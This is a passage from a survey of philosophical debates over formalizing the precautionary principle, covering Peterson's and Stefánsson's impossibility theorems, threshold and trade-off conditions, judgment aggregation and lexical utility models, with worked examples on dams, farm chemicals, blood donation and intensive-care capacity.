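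Peterson replied to the general worry by suggesting that the theorem be extended to incomparable acts. As Stewart quotes him, he proposed that if X and Y are incomparable and an agent may rationally choose X, she may also rationally choose Y. Combined with a suitable new trade-off condition, this could conflict with PP(δ). If the low and medium dams were incomparable, a planner who may choose the low dam could also choose the medium one, but PP(δ) would forbid choosing the medium dam if the difference in danger were large enough.

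Peterson admitted that the proposal was controversial, because it may expose people to money pumps. Suppose a planner has approval for the low dam and finds it incomparable with the medium dam. The proposal permits her to switch. If the medium dam is also incomparable with a low dam that costs a million dollars more, she may switch again. If she makes both switches, she ends up with the low dam she started with and has wasted a million dollars.

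The dams can also illustrate another reason Stewart gives to doubt the proposal. Suppose a government accepts two rankings as reasonable, one that puts growth first (high, medium, low) and one that puts safety first (low, medium, high). Any two of the dams are incomparable, because the rankings order every pair differently. If a dam is acceptable when it comes top of at least one ranking, the government may choose the high dam or the low dam but not the medium one. Peterson's proposal would also allow the medium dam. Neither allowing the medium dam nor ruling it out is obviously irrational, so a conflict between precaution and the proposal would prove little.

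Peterson offered the proposal only to illustrate how such a theorem might work. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could carry out the proposal, because both the trade-off condition and the requirement of a complete ranking would have to change. Stewart later carried it out using a different approach.

Where catastrophic and ordinary outcomes conflict, Boyer-Kassem found no defence of the trade-off condition from Peterson, only a concession that the intuition behind it is at odds with precaution. If an advocate of precaution violates the condition, Boyer-Kassem asks "so what?", because she never accepted it. He thinks whether to accept the condition depends on how a person values different kinds of outcomes, not on rationality.

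Boyer-Kassem's reply is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't resolve the conflict, because it restates the theorem from the advocate's side. Someone accused of violating transitivity could say just as truly that she never accepted it, and the interesting question would be what follows from rejecting it. An advocate of PP(δ) must accept that no gain in ordinary goods can justify a sufficient increase in danger. If she would keep a region poor for that reason, Peterson's theorem gives her no reason to change her mind. But if she would build the more dangerous dam once the gain was large enough, she has accepted the kind of trade-off that PP(δ) forbids and cannot use Boyer-Kassem's reply.

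Stefánsson sees no need to seriously discuss the view that no trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods is ever acceptable. He considers it too implausible, and admits that he has little hope of persuading anyone who believes it. His dismissal is understandable, but PP(δ) does not require quite so extreme a view, since it rules out only the larger trade-offs.

### Only the most likely catastrophe

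Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that PP(δ) compares only the most likely catastrophe of each act. His example is a leaking nuclear plant and a repair team that might die fixing it. In a simplified version, the team can reach the leak through the pump room, where it will die if the pump explodes, or through a tunnel, where it will die if any of five valves bursts. At most one of these six parts will fail.

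| | Nothing fails (60%) | Pump explodes (15%) | One of five valves bursts (5% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump room | Leak repaired | Team dies | Leak repaired |
| Tunnel | Leak repaired | Leak repaired | Team dies |

The team has a 15% chance of dying in the pump room and a 25% chance of dying in the tunnel. Nearly any version of precaution would favour the pump room, and so would expected utility. But if each valve counts as a separate state, the most likely catastrophe in the tunnel has a probability of only 5%. If ten percentage points is a sufficient difference, PP(δ) then favours the tunnel, the more dangerous route. Merging the five valves into a single state raises the tunnel's figure to 25% and makes PP(δ) favour the pump room, so its recommendation depends on how the states are divided.

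Peterson replied that such dependence is not necessarily a drawback, because some traditional decision rules share it. For example, the principle of insufficient reason treats states as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise, so its probabilities change if someone splits a state in two. Peterson also called the merged table "better". Boyer-Kassem answered that the principle is a poor precedent because it is notorious for this problem. He also objected that Peterson did not say why the merged table is better, and noted that Peterson's own textbook says it "seems question begging" to prefer one of two such formulations.

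Stefánsson supplies the missing reason for treating the five valves as one state. Decision theorists who follow Savage distinguish states by the outcomes they produce, and the five valves lead to the same outcomes for both routes. This resolves the repair team case but not every similar one. Boyer-Kassem mentions a vaccine that might cause heart failure or, less often, kidney failure. These are different outcomes, and medical experts would want to consider both.

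Grouping all such harms together as "catastrophe" also ignores differences in severity. Two vaccines might have the same total chance of a catastrophic side effect although the side effects of one are much worse, and PP(δ) could not distinguish between them. Stefánsson therefore limits PP(δ) to acts with a single catastrophic outcome each. He adds that even Savage's theory can give different advice when someone divides the states differently. Among the traditional theories, only Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory and those based on it avoid this dependence on how the states are divided.

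Boyer-Kassem has a good objection to PP(δ) as a general statement of precaution, but it does not defeat the theorem. He also says that the proof relies on considering only one catastrophic outcome per act, which seems mistaken. Each dam has only one catastrophic outcome, a collapse, so the probability of its most likely catastrophe is also its total probability of catastrophe. A rule that added up the probabilities of all catastrophes would therefore compare the dams in the same way as PP(δ), and would conflict with the trade-off condition for the same reason.

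Boyer-Kassem also conjectured that a rule that considers how likely and how bad each of several catastrophes is would be consistent with the rest of decision theory. The conjecture is partly right. For example, a rule could rank acts by the expected badness of their catastrophes and use ordinary goods only to break ties. It would choose the pump room no matter how the valves were divided. Like the rule that ranks acts by their total probability of catastrophe, it would satisfy dominance, completeness and transitivity but not the trade-off condition.

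Boyer-Kassem later adopted a model of this kind himself. In *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) use lexical utilities, which place catastrophes in a higher tier than ordinary outcomes. The model gives up continuity when catastrophes are possible, but the agent still maximizes a form of expected utility. They conclude that precaution and expected utility theory are compatible, and they list Boyer-Kassem's 2017 papers among the works that had held otherwise.

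## Stefánsson's theorems on small differences and thresholds, 2019

An advocate of precaution who follows Boyer-Kassem and simply rejects the trade-off condition may become an absolutist. If no gain in ordinary goods can make up for any increase in the chance of catastrophe, then a government must not build a dam that would end poverty in a country if the dam's chance of collapse is one in a billion higher than the alternative's. Most advocates do not want to defend this. Stefánsson, whose paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in June 2019, thinks they have two ways to avoid it. They can ignore small differences in catastrophic risk, as in PP(δ), or accept catastrophic risks up to some level, as in the threshold version.

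He grants that other provisos are possible, but suspects they would bring the principle too close to expected utility for its supporters to accept. He proves a theorem against each of the two provisos.

### Replacing "precisely" with "at least"

Both theorems rely on a weaker trade-off condition than Peterson's. Under *Weak Archimedes*, some nonnegligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophic outcome can be *at least* counterbalanced by making a better ordinary outcome more likely relative to a worse one. In the list notation, for an act [a, b, …, c, p] there are numbers j, k, l and m for which

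[aʲ, bᵏ, …, cˡ, pᵐ] ≽ [a, b, …, c, p],

where both a and p are more likely on the left. Peterson's condition has ∼ where this one has ≽.

The change answers Steel's complaint that nobody with rough information could name an exact offset. Suppose that a good outcome is worth 1 and a poor one 0, and that a planner knows only that an excellent one is worth between 2 and 3 and a catastrophe between −50 and −200. A policy moves 0.4 percentage points of probability from the poor outcome to the catastrophe, which lowers expected value by between 0.2 and 0.8. To balance this exactly, the policy would also have to move between 10 and 80 percentage points from the good outcome to the excellent one, depending on the true values. The planner cannot say how many, but she can be sure that 80 are enough, which is all that Weak Archimedes requires.

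Steel could object that even these ranges are numbers, and that his planner has only categories. The planner would then have to rely on clear cases, such as a slight increase in danger that comes with excellent prospects for nearly everyone. Stefánsson contends that even a defender of precaution should accept some trade-offs of this kind. Such trade-offs do not require a common unit of value, since people can judge one policy to be at least as good as another without one.

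### Three small steps

Peterson's short proof needs a single trade-off large enough to count as "sufficient" under PP(δ). Stefánsson builds a chain of trade-offs, each of which may be too small for PP(δ) to apply.

Suppose engineers can raise a dam up to three times. Each raise increases the chance of collapse by 0.4 percentage points, and the extra electricity at least makes up for this. The government counts a difference of one percentage point as sufficient.

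| | Chance of collapse | Compared with the previous height | Compared with the original height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dam | 2.0% | | |
| Raised once | 2.4% | At least as good | 0.4 points: PP(δ) does not apply |
| Raised twice | 2.8% | At least as good | 0.8 points: PP(δ) does not apply |
| Raised three times | 3.2% | At least as good | 1.2 points: worse under PP(δ) |

The contradiction takes three lines.

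1. By Weak Archimedes, each height is at least as good as the one before.
2. By transitivity, the dam raised three times is at least as good as the original.
3. The original is 1.2 points less likely to collapse, the catastrophe is the same, and a 2% chance is not negligible. By PP(δ), the original is strictly better.

So no decision rule satisfies PP(δ), Weak Archimedes and transitivity together. Unlike Peterson's theorem, this one does not have dominance as a condition. It does not require completeness either, so the government cannot avoid the conflict by leaving some pairs of dams unranked. Stefánsson notes in a footnote that the proof also works with a condition weaker than transitivity, under which the first option in a chain cannot be strictly preferred to the last if each option is at least as good as the one before it.

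Suppose a government keeps PP(δ) and the trade-offs but gives up transitivity, and the extra electricity more than makes up for the danger each time the dam is raised. Then raising the dam once is better than leaving it at its original height, raising it twice is better than once, and raising it three times is better than twice, but the original height is better than raising it three times. For Stefánsson, a decision rule selects the options to which no other option is preferred. When all four heights are available, each has another that is preferred to it, so the rule selects nothing.

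PP(δ) also runs into contradiction when the evidence is coarse. If the planner can sort the danger only into Steel's four grades, from merely possible to strongly supported, the smallest increase is one whole grade. A single trade-off then contradicts PP(δ) if one grade is a sufficient difference, and two trade-offs contradict it if a sufficient difference is two grades.

Stefánsson leaves open whether someone can reject Weak Archimedes without being an absolutist, but a plausible position of this kind is also hard to find. A planner might, for example, let ordinary goods outweigh only negligible increases in risk. But a thousand increases of 0.001 points add up to a full point, so if she accepts that many in a row, she has the same problem over a longer chain.

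### Whether the steps add up

The proof also needs the technical assumption that Stefánsson found in Peterson's argument: unless a catastrophe is already almost certain, some possible act is *sufficiently* more likely to lead to it. As with Peterson's theorem, the assumption is not enough if the acceptable trade-offs shrink so quickly that they never add up to a sufficient difference. The formal version of Weak Archimedes allows such trade-offs because it omits the word "nonnegligible" and sets no minimum size for a step.

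For example, suppose a planner maximizes expected utility and thinks a collapse is 99 times as bad as the gap between the best and worst ordinary outcomes. She will never accept a full extra percentage point of risk. But she can accept a smaller increase in exchange for better ordinary prospects whenever those prospects can be improved, so she satisfies PP(δ), transitivity and the formal version of Weak Archimedes. The theorem therefore needs a minimum step size to exclude her.

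Adding one repairs the proof, because enough steps of 0.4 points, or of any other fixed size, will eventually exceed whatever counts as sufficient. It also makes the trade-off condition more demanding. An advocate now has to accept that however much risk a society has already taken on for the sake of prosperity, some further benefit would always justify another step. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how good ordinary outcomes can get may reasonably deny this. But the theorem is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that saving more lives or lifting more people out of poverty could always justify a little more danger.

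### Tolerating risks up to a threshold

A fixed threshold prevents the cycle by blocking the last step of the chain. If the government rejects any dam with more than a 3% chance of collapse whenever a safer one is available, it can raise the dam twice but not a third time, however much electricity the third addition would bring.

In general, a planner can put every act at or below the threshold ahead of every act above it, and use expected utility within each group. This ranking is complete and transitive. Stefánsson sees this as a reason to prefer the threshold version to PP(δ). (The threshold may lie where risks become negligible, although Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a normative theory of decision-making has no place for ignoring small risks.)

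The threshold version conflicts directly with Weak Archimedes only when an act's risk is exactly at the threshold. Any increase then takes the risk over the threshold, and no benefit can make up for that. So Stefánsson weakens the trade-off condition again by exempting acts that start exactly at the threshold.

The exemption is just wide enough to avoid the conflict if acceptable increases in risk can be arbitrarily small. If they had a minimum size of 0.4 percentage points, an act with a 2.8% risk would also have no acceptable increase that stayed under a 3% threshold, and the conflict would return. The weakened condition must therefore allow the shrinking steps that create a problem for the chain argument. This makes it harder to use one trade-off condition for both theorems, although the theorem about thresholds doesn't need steps of any particular size.

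### Judging a plan by its parts

The threshold version conflicts with a condition that Stefánsson calls *Sub-alternative Dominance*. Under this condition, one plan is at least as good as another if both can be divided into matching parts that do not interact, and each part of the first plan is at least as good as the matching part of the second.

Stefánsson gives the example of choosing between living in Boston and Miami. Someone who finds the overall comparison too difficult might compare the cities season by season. If she prefers Boston in every season, it would be odd for her to move to Miami.

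The seasons are parts of a plan that all happen, whereas only one state of the world happens. If two parts of a plan will both happen, and each has a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is higher than 0.6%. Dividing a plan by states cannot hide a danger in this way, because the overall chance cannot exceed the chance in the most dangerous state. For example, if a plan has a 0.6% chance of ending in catastrophe when the summer is wet and the same chance when it is dry, its overall chance is 0.6%.

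Without the proviso about interaction, the condition would be false. A person may prefer a few drinks to none on any given evening of the year, and still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. This can be rational, because terrible remorse the next day may become more likely the more often she has been drinking. The proviso, condition C, requires that the relative likelihood and the relative desirability of each part's possible outcomes be the same whether or not the rest of the plan goes ahead. It excludes the drinking case because the likelihoods change. It would also exclude a case involving two chemicals if the side effects of one were worse when the other was present.

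### The theorem with two chemicals

Suppose a regulator tolerates a chance of up to 1% that farm chemicals will wipe out a region's pollinating insects. Wheat farmers and fruit growers each use an old chemical with a 0.2% chance of wiping out the insects. Each group applies to replace its chemical with a new one that has a 0.6% chance and gives much larger harvests. The chemicals act independently.

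| | Wheat | Orchards | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old chemicals | 0.2% | 0.2% | About 0.4% |
| Approve the new chemicals | 0.6% | 0.6% | About 1.2% |

The figure for the two new chemicals is 1 − 0.994², or 1.196%.

1. Suppose the larger harvest at least makes up for 0.4 points of added risk in each case, which is the kind of trade-off that the weakened condition allows. Then the new chemical is at least as good as the old one for wheat, and likewise for orchards.
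2. By Sub-alternative Dominance, approving both new chemicals is at least as good as keeping both old ones.
3. The joint risk is below 1% with the old chemicals and above 1% with the new ones. Under the threshold version, keeping the old ones is strictly better, which contradicts step 2.

(One could object that the insects can die out only once, so the second chemical does less harm if the first has already killed them. But the chance that both new chemicals would be lethal is only about 1 in 28,000, and this overlap is already taken out of the 1.196%.)

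The conflict remains however far the steps shrink below 0.4 points. If each old chemical had a risk of about 0.501%, the two together would be exactly at the 1% threshold, though each alone would be well below it. Even a slight increase in both risks would then take the pair over the threshold. So even the planner whose acceptable trade-offs shrink towards nothing cannot combine the threshold version with Sub-alternative Dominance. The only technical assumption is that someone can in principle raise a tolerable risk until it crosses the threshold, which is hard to deny if the threshold is to affect any decisions.

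PP(δ) has the same problem when there are enough parts. With three crops instead of two, the joint risk is about 0.6% with the old chemicals and 1.8% with the new ones. The difference is more than one percentage point, so under PP(δ) the old chemicals are better as a set, although no single replacement adds more than 0.4 points. Stefánsson concludes that his results are in one respect worse for PP(δ), because it conflicts with both transitivity and Sub-alternative Dominance, while the threshold version conflicts only with Sub-alternative Dominance. But only the threshold version needs a special exemption from Weak Archimedes.

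### Why approvals cannot be decided one at a time

Stefánsson admits that a defender might be able to accept violating Sub-alternative Dominance, since it is less clearly a requirement of consistency than transitivity. His main complaint is practical. A regulator who follows the threshold version cannot safely judge each chemical when a farmer applies for it. She would have to consider together every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval. Otherwise she may approve each one correctly and end up with a set that her rule forbids. The same rule could imply that the US government is doing enough to prevent environmental catastrophes in each part of the economy, but not in the economy as a whole.

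If the regulator approves 100 independent chemicals that each have a 0.6% chance of wiping out the insects, the overall chance is about 45%. It would be strange to call this policy cautious just because each chemical's risk was below 1%. The same would apply to an agency that approved AI models one by one.

The regulator could keep the total at 1% by lowering the threshold for each chemical to about 0.5% for two chemicals, 0.1% for ten and 0.01% for a hundred, but she does not know how many companies will apply. Stefánsson considers letting the threshold vary enough to satisfy Sub-alternative Dominance in every situation, and doubts that such a rule could give practical guidance or avoid being ad hoc.

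She could instead keep a running total and refuse any application that would take it above 1%. A cap on pollution works this way, and it does not require her to foresee every application. But it guarantees only that the total stays within the limit, and which chemicals she approves depends on who applies first. Suppose the new wheat chemical brings a modest gain and the new orchard chemical a huge one. If the wheat farmers apply first, she approves their chemical, which brings the total to about 0.8%. When the fruit growers apply, she has to refuse them or withdraw an approval that the wheat farmers now rely on. A regulator who maximized expected utility could avoid most of this difficulty by weighing each added risk against the benefit, but she would not have the limit on total risk that the advocate of a threshold wanted.

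So the practical difficulty is real, but it seems to come from limiting a total, not from confusion. Someone who lives among the orchards cares about the chance that the insects will disappear, however many chemicals are responsible. Stefánsson (2024) restated both results in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* and still held that a risk manager could not safely apply the principle unless she could foresee all future decisions and recall all past ones. But he added that precaution is "by no means the only" choice principle with this kind of conflict. When many acts each do trivial harm but together do serious harm, a great many rules give different answers for the single act and for the whole series.

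### Cases outside the theorems

Stefánsson considers precaution only as a decision rule, not as a guide to belief, to framing a problem or to choosing a decision rule. His results don't cover decisions made under complete ignorance or choices in which people know that their list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

These exclusions are narrower than they may sound, because scientific uncertainty is not the same as ignorance. Aven distinguishes between having an accurate model with very uncertain inputs and having no accurate model at all. Stefánsson applies the distinction to solar geoengineering, whose effect on warming may be a case of the first kind. Its overall effects are a case of the second, since nobody can list everything that might go wrong. In both cases, partial data, general theories and expert opinion can still give a planner grounds for comparing some likelihoods.

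A referee objected that such comparisons deserve little weight when the knowledge behind them is so poor. Stefánsson agrees that they deserve less weight than a probability based on long experience. One might even understand the precautionary principle as a way of giving them less weight. But ignoring them entirely would discard useful information, and the theorems apply to a rule that gives them some weight.

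### Boyer-Kassem's comment from judgment aggregation

According to the research index RePEc, the issue that contained the paper also carried short comments by Aven and Boyer-Kassem and a two-page reply by Stefánsson. In *Comment*, Boyer-Kassem (2019) draws on judgment aggregation theory to challenge the scope of the results. This theory studies how a group can consistently combine its members' opinions on linked questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of a city council that votes on whether to build a bridge and on the reasons for and against it.

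A group's judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) traces the theory of such cases to a paradox described by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, and to a related dilemma described by the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit and Christian List turned that dilemma into an impossibility theorem. For example, suppose three experts assessing the two new farm chemicals all accept the 1% threshold but disagree about the risks.

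| | Wheat chemical | Orchard chemical | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.3%: approve | 0.3%: approve | About 0.6%: approve |
| Expert B | 0.3%: approve | 1.5%: refuse | About 1.8%: refuse |
| Expert C | 1.5%: refuse | 0.3%: approve | About 1.8%: refuse |
| Majority | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The majority approves each chemical but refuses the pair, although no single expert does both. The experts need not believe in precaution, since three people who maximized expected utility with different estimates could also vote this way.

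This weakens Stefánsson's claim that any good rule for choosing between risky public policies satisfies Sub-alternative Dominance. A panel that decides by majority vote can violate that condition whatever its members think about catastrophes, so a violation is not a defect specific to precaution. Majority voting can also violate transitivity. If three ministers rank three dams, from best to worst, as low, medium, high; medium, high, low; and high, low, medium, then majorities prefer the low dam to the medium one, the medium to the high, and the high to the low.

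But the contradictions in the theorems arise even when people agree. If all three experts put the risk of each new chemical at 0.6%, they will unanimously approve each one and unanimously refuse the pair. A single planner with settled estimates has the same problem. Judgment aggregation therefore gives a defender some reason to doubt that public bodies must satisfy every condition, but it does not make the conditions compatible.

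The similar faults of majority voting are also a weak excuse for a rule. In *Scientific expertise and risk aggregation*, Boyer-Kassem argues that majority rule has significant drawbacks when panel members differ in their estimates of a risk or in how much risk they find acceptable. A government that agreed with him might look for a better way to combine its experts' opinions, but it would still have to decide what to do about two chemicals that are acceptable separately and too dangerous together.

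## Lexical utilities and the problem of where catastrophe begins, 2017 to 2025

In 2021 the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches formalized the precautionary principle as a rule that ranks acts by their chance of catastrophe and uses ordinary goods only to break ties. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, extended it to several catastrophes at once. Such rules use *lexical* utilities, named after the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. Bartha and his co-authors keep the probabilities and expected values of standard decision theory and change only the structure of utility, whereas Peterson treats precaution mainly as a rule for people who have no numerical estimates.

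### Two utilities instead of one

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why we can't give catastrophe priority over everything else by assigning it a utility of minus infinity. In the paper's example, a patient will die without treatment, and each of three medicines would cure her, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. If a death has a utility of minus infinity, any chance of death has an expected utility of minus infinity, because infinity multiplied by a small probability is still infinite. The three medicines therefore rank equally, and the doctor may choose any of them.

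In 2017 Bartha and DesRoches tried to repair this problem with a relative notion of infinite value, which they used to defend the priority of the natural environment. Their 2021 model does without infinity. As Stefánsson presents it, each outcome has two finite utilities. The first, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits in the usual way. An agent calculates an expected value for each:

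EU₁(X) = Σ P(s | X) · u₁(X(s))

EU₂(X) = Σ P(s | X) · u₂(X(s))

Here P(s | X) is the probability of state s if the agent chooses act X. Act X is better than act Y if EU₁(X) > EU₁(Y), or if EU₁(X) = EU₁(Y) and EU₂(X) > EU₂(Y).

Since u₁ is always −1 or 0, EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe. The three medicines have EU₁ values of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor has to choose the safest.

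The rule is less appealing when the safer option is much worse in other ways. Suppose a government can build a large dam or a small one, and ordinary utility is 0 if the dam collapses.

| | Chance of collapse | EU₁ | Ordinary utility if the dam holds | EU₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 2.00% | −0.0200 | 100 | 98 |
| Small dam | 1.99% | −0.0199 | 1 | 0.98 |

The small dam is better, because its chance of collapse is lower by 0.01 percentage points. Multiplying the large dam's benefits by a million would not change the ranking. A planner who maximized expected utility and assigned a collapse a utility of −900 would count the extra danger as a loss of about 0.09, against a gain of 97.

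### How the model avoids the theorems

Peterson's first theorem depends on the clause of PP(α) that makes equally dangerous acts equally good. The lexical model has no such clause, because it breaks these ties by ordinary utility.

If both floods in that theorem's example have a first utility of −1, the two flood-control plans tie on EU₁, and the second utility would have to reflect the extra deaths in the larger flood. It is more natural to let the first utility take other values, as Steel and Bartha allow. With −1 for the smaller flood and −100 for the larger, the plans have EU₁ values of −3.07 and −7.03, so the better plan ranks higher.

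The model avoids Peterson's second theorem by keeping PP(δ) and giving up the trade-off condition. It also gives up Weak Archimedes, so Stefánsson's two arguments from 2019 fail at their first step. Raising a dam would increase its chance of collapse from 2% to 2.4%, so under the model no amount of electricity justifies even the first raise. The regulator refuses the new wheat chemical because 0.6% is more than 0.2%, and she refuses the new orchard chemical for the same reason. Her judgments of the chemicals separately therefore don't conflict with her judgment of them together.

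The model violates only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, continuity, and for the same reason that strict caution does. Smith notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves mentioned the possibility of such preferences and that Melvin Hausner worked out the mathematics in 1954.

Bartha and DesRoches have produced a precise version of precaution that is free of contradiction, but it is the absolutist version that most advocates had hoped to avoid. They admit that their model has counterintuitive "absolutist" implications, which they think they can justify. The second utility, which covers ordinary goods, would also seldom affect the decisions of someone who followed the rule to the letter, because two real policies almost never have exactly the same chance of catastrophe.

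### A useful approximation

Part of the defence is practical and draws on remarks by the philosopher Andreas Christiansen. In a high-stakes decision, the probabilities and utilities may be too unclear to calculate expected utility or to show whether a person's preferences are continuous. Or her preferences may be discontinuous only locally, within the range of probabilities and utilities that could realistically arise. In either case she still has to act, and the lexical model gives her a simple reason for taking precautions. Steel and Bartha add that even if the model is not quite right in theory, it may be a good enough approximation and lead to better results than a model that needs precise probabilities.

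The two dams show when this defence works. Suppose the planner really does maximize expected utility, and a collapse has a utility of −L. The small dam is better if

0.0001 × L > 97,

which is true if L is above about 970,000. A planner who is sure that a collapse would be at least that bad can follow the lexical rule without estimating L any further, and she will make the same choice as someone with perfect information. If L is 10 billion and ordinary benefits never exceed 100, the two methods agree whenever the risks differ by more than 1 in 100 million.

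The approximation fails when the difference in risk is smaller, or when the planner has called something a catastrophe that is only moderately worse than an ordinary loss. So the practical defence supports giving catastrophe priority when there are large differences in the risk of enormous disasters, where expected utility would also recommend precaution, but not when the difference is tiny.

### Dividing a budget among catastrophes

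Critics often say that precaution cannot explain how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes, or between catastrophes and ordinary problems. Steel and Bartha respond by proving which divisions maximize lexical utility under different assumptions. If several equally bad catastrophes could happen together, a planner should minimize the expected number of them. Steel and Bartha call a catastrophe *terminal* if "it makes no difference what happens afterward", and for these the planner should instead minimize the probability that any occurs.

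Suppose a flood has a probability of 8% and an epidemic 4%, and a government has three units of money, each of which halves the risk it is spent on. To minimize the expected number of disasters, the government should spend the first unit on the flood, where it removes four percentage points instead of two. Both risks are then 4%, so it should spend one of the remaining units on each.

The two goals can require different budgets. Suppose two hazards are independent, and the government can either eliminate one or reduce both.

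| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate hazard B | 38% | 0% | 0.38 | 38% |
| Reduce both | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 36% |

If the hazards are floods in two different valleys, the government should eliminate hazard B, because that leads to fewer floods on average. But if either hazard would wipe out humanity, the government should reduce both, because there is a 4% chance that both would otherwise occur, and in that case eliminating only hazard B would not prevent extinction.

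Steel and Bartha also explain how their model can recommend a balance between preventing disasters and other concerns, even though it ranks any reduction in catastrophic risk above every ordinary use of the money. In the flood and epidemic example, spending keeps halving the risks but never eliminates them, so the government would never build a school. It would fund schools only if more prevention no longer reduced the risk at all, or if schools reduced the risk too. One way to meet the first condition is to leave remote dangers out of the calculation. Stefánsson quotes Steel and Bartha as saying that decision models "often assume that some unlikely yet possible events will not occur". That may be sensible, but the balance then depends on which events the modeller leaves out.

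### Blood donation and ethical catastrophes

A precaution can also be a serious wrong in itself. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne add a third utility to the model for such cases, and their main example is barring men who have sex with men from giving blood. Tests cannot detect HIV for about ten days after infection, so health agencies use questionnaires to exclude donors from groups where HIV is more common. Critics object that agencies exclude these men for their sexual orientation but ask heterosexual donors about risky behaviour, such as a recent change of partner.

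Suppose excluding the men has an ethical utility of −1, and admitting them leads to an infected transfusion with probability p. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne imagine several people who agree on these facts but arrange the utilities differently.

| | Order of the utilities | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Infection, then discrimination, then ordinary goods | Exclude if p is above zero |
| Bob | Discrimination, then infection, then ordinary goods | Admit |
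| Carmen | Infection and discrimination together, then ordinary goods | Depends on p |
| Fuyumi | Everything together | Depends on p and on ordinary goods |

Carmen has to say how bad discrimination is compared with an infection. If she gives discrimination a utility of −0.01 instead of −1, she admits the men when p is below 1% and excludes them when p is above 1%. Fuyumi maximizes ordinary expected utility. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne suggest that French policy, which began with a ban and gradually relaxed it, moved from Anna's view to Carmen's and perhaps to Bob's.

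Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne find the same structure in a 2016 proposal by the former French president Nicolas Sarkozy, who appealed to the precautionary principle to justify detaining some of the people whom the intelligence services had listed as possible threats. His critics cited the presumption of innocence, which is also a kind of precaution because it forbids punishing people when there is even a small chance that they are innocent. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne conclude that people in such disputes should ask which outcomes count as catastrophes and which of them to avoid first, rather than whether precaution should prevail.

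This describes the disagreement well, but Anna's position is less stable than the table suggests, because the example assumes that excluding these men reduces the risk of infection to zero. Any group of donors has some chance of passing on an undetected infection, so her ordering would exclude all other donors too, unless she also counted a blood shortage as a catastrophe. The model doesn't determine whether she should, since Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne let each person decide what is catastrophic.

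### One more patient in intensive care

Some catastrophes have a natural boundary. Human extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, and the same may be true of the collapse of an ecosystem. But many of the harms that precaution deals with come in degrees, such as the number of people who fall ill in an epidemic. Stefánsson argues that for these harms, the lexical model must either let a trivial difference have enormous consequences, permit people to choose in circles, or leave them with no permissible choice.

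Suppose that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a government decides that 1,000 patients needing intensive care in a month would be a catastrophe. Its health advisers agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 999, so the government plans to avoid a lockdown for the economic gain. A fringe expert then says the number would be 1,000. Everyone considers him the least reliable person present, but there is some chance he is right. Under the lexical model, no economic gain can now justify avoiding the lockdown, even though a large enough gain could justify risking 999 patients.

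The government can make sense of this only if the thousandth patient matters enormously from society's point of view. Perhaps the hospitals have only 999 intensive-care beds, so one more patient would force doctors to decide whom to leave untreated. Stefánsson grants that this is tragic for the patient who gets no bed, but it is only one patient, and each of the thousand has on average a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that person. It doesn't help to say that the harm grows ever faster and becomes infinite at 1,000, because the last patient still turns a finite harm into an infinite one.

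Steel and Bartha suggest in a discussion of triage that each patient's death might be a catastrophe. This would remove the arbitrary cut-off for what counts as catastrophic, and the staff of a small intensive-care unit may see deaths this way. Stefánsson replies that a single death is not a catastrophe for a whole society. If it were, no economic gain could justify a policy that made one death even slightly more likely.

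### A vague line

The natural response is that no exact number marks where catastrophe begins. Suppose that 800 patients are clearly not a catastrophe, 1,200 clearly are, and one extra patient never turns a non-catastrophe into a catastrophe. The government considers 401 policies. The first risks at most 800 patients, the next at most 801, and so on up to 1,200, and each brings a larger economic gain than the one before.

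For each policy, a large enough extra gain makes up for one more patient, so the second policy is better than the first, the third better than the second, and so on to the last. But the last policy risks a clear catastrophe and the first does not, so the first is better than the last whatever the gain, and the government's preferences run in a circle. Stefánsson's earlier planner got into a similar circle by raising a dam several times, but her trade-offs involved a higher chance of the same disaster. Here each step makes the outcome itself slightly worse. The circle is awkward for the lexical model, which Bartha and DesRoches recommend partly because it satisfies transitivity.

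A defender could say instead that for some neighbouring policies it is indeterminate which is better, and that it is also indeterminate where this indeterminacy starts. The government still needs to know what to do when it has to choose between two such policies. If it may choose either, it may still go step by step from the first policy to the last, and then back to the first. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible option, which is the paralysis Sunstein complained about. If it is indeterminate what it may choose, the question of what it should do comes up again.

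The paralysis seems easy to avoid, and circular choices are less serious when the government can see all the policies at once. Suppose the line could reasonably be drawn at any number from 801 to 1,200. The best policy for each line allows for a maximum of one patient fewer than the line. If the government may choose any policy that is best on some reasonable line, it can set the maximum anywhere from 800 to 1,199 patients, but not at 1,200. Each choice between neighbouring policies is also permissible on some reasonable line, so a government that receives the options one at a time could keep accepting one more patient until it reaches a clear catastrophe. It could prevent this by choosing a line in advance and keeping to it, but one patient would then be decisive again.

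Stefánsson acknowledges that his examples depend on unrealistically exact predictions and unusual sets of options, and that people who use the model may often do better than those who attempt an expected utility calculation. He also accepts that the model may represent precaution faithfully, as Bartha and DesRoches say it does. In that case the trilemma is a problem for the precautionary principle itself, rather than for a particular way to formalize it.

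### The Large Hadron Collider

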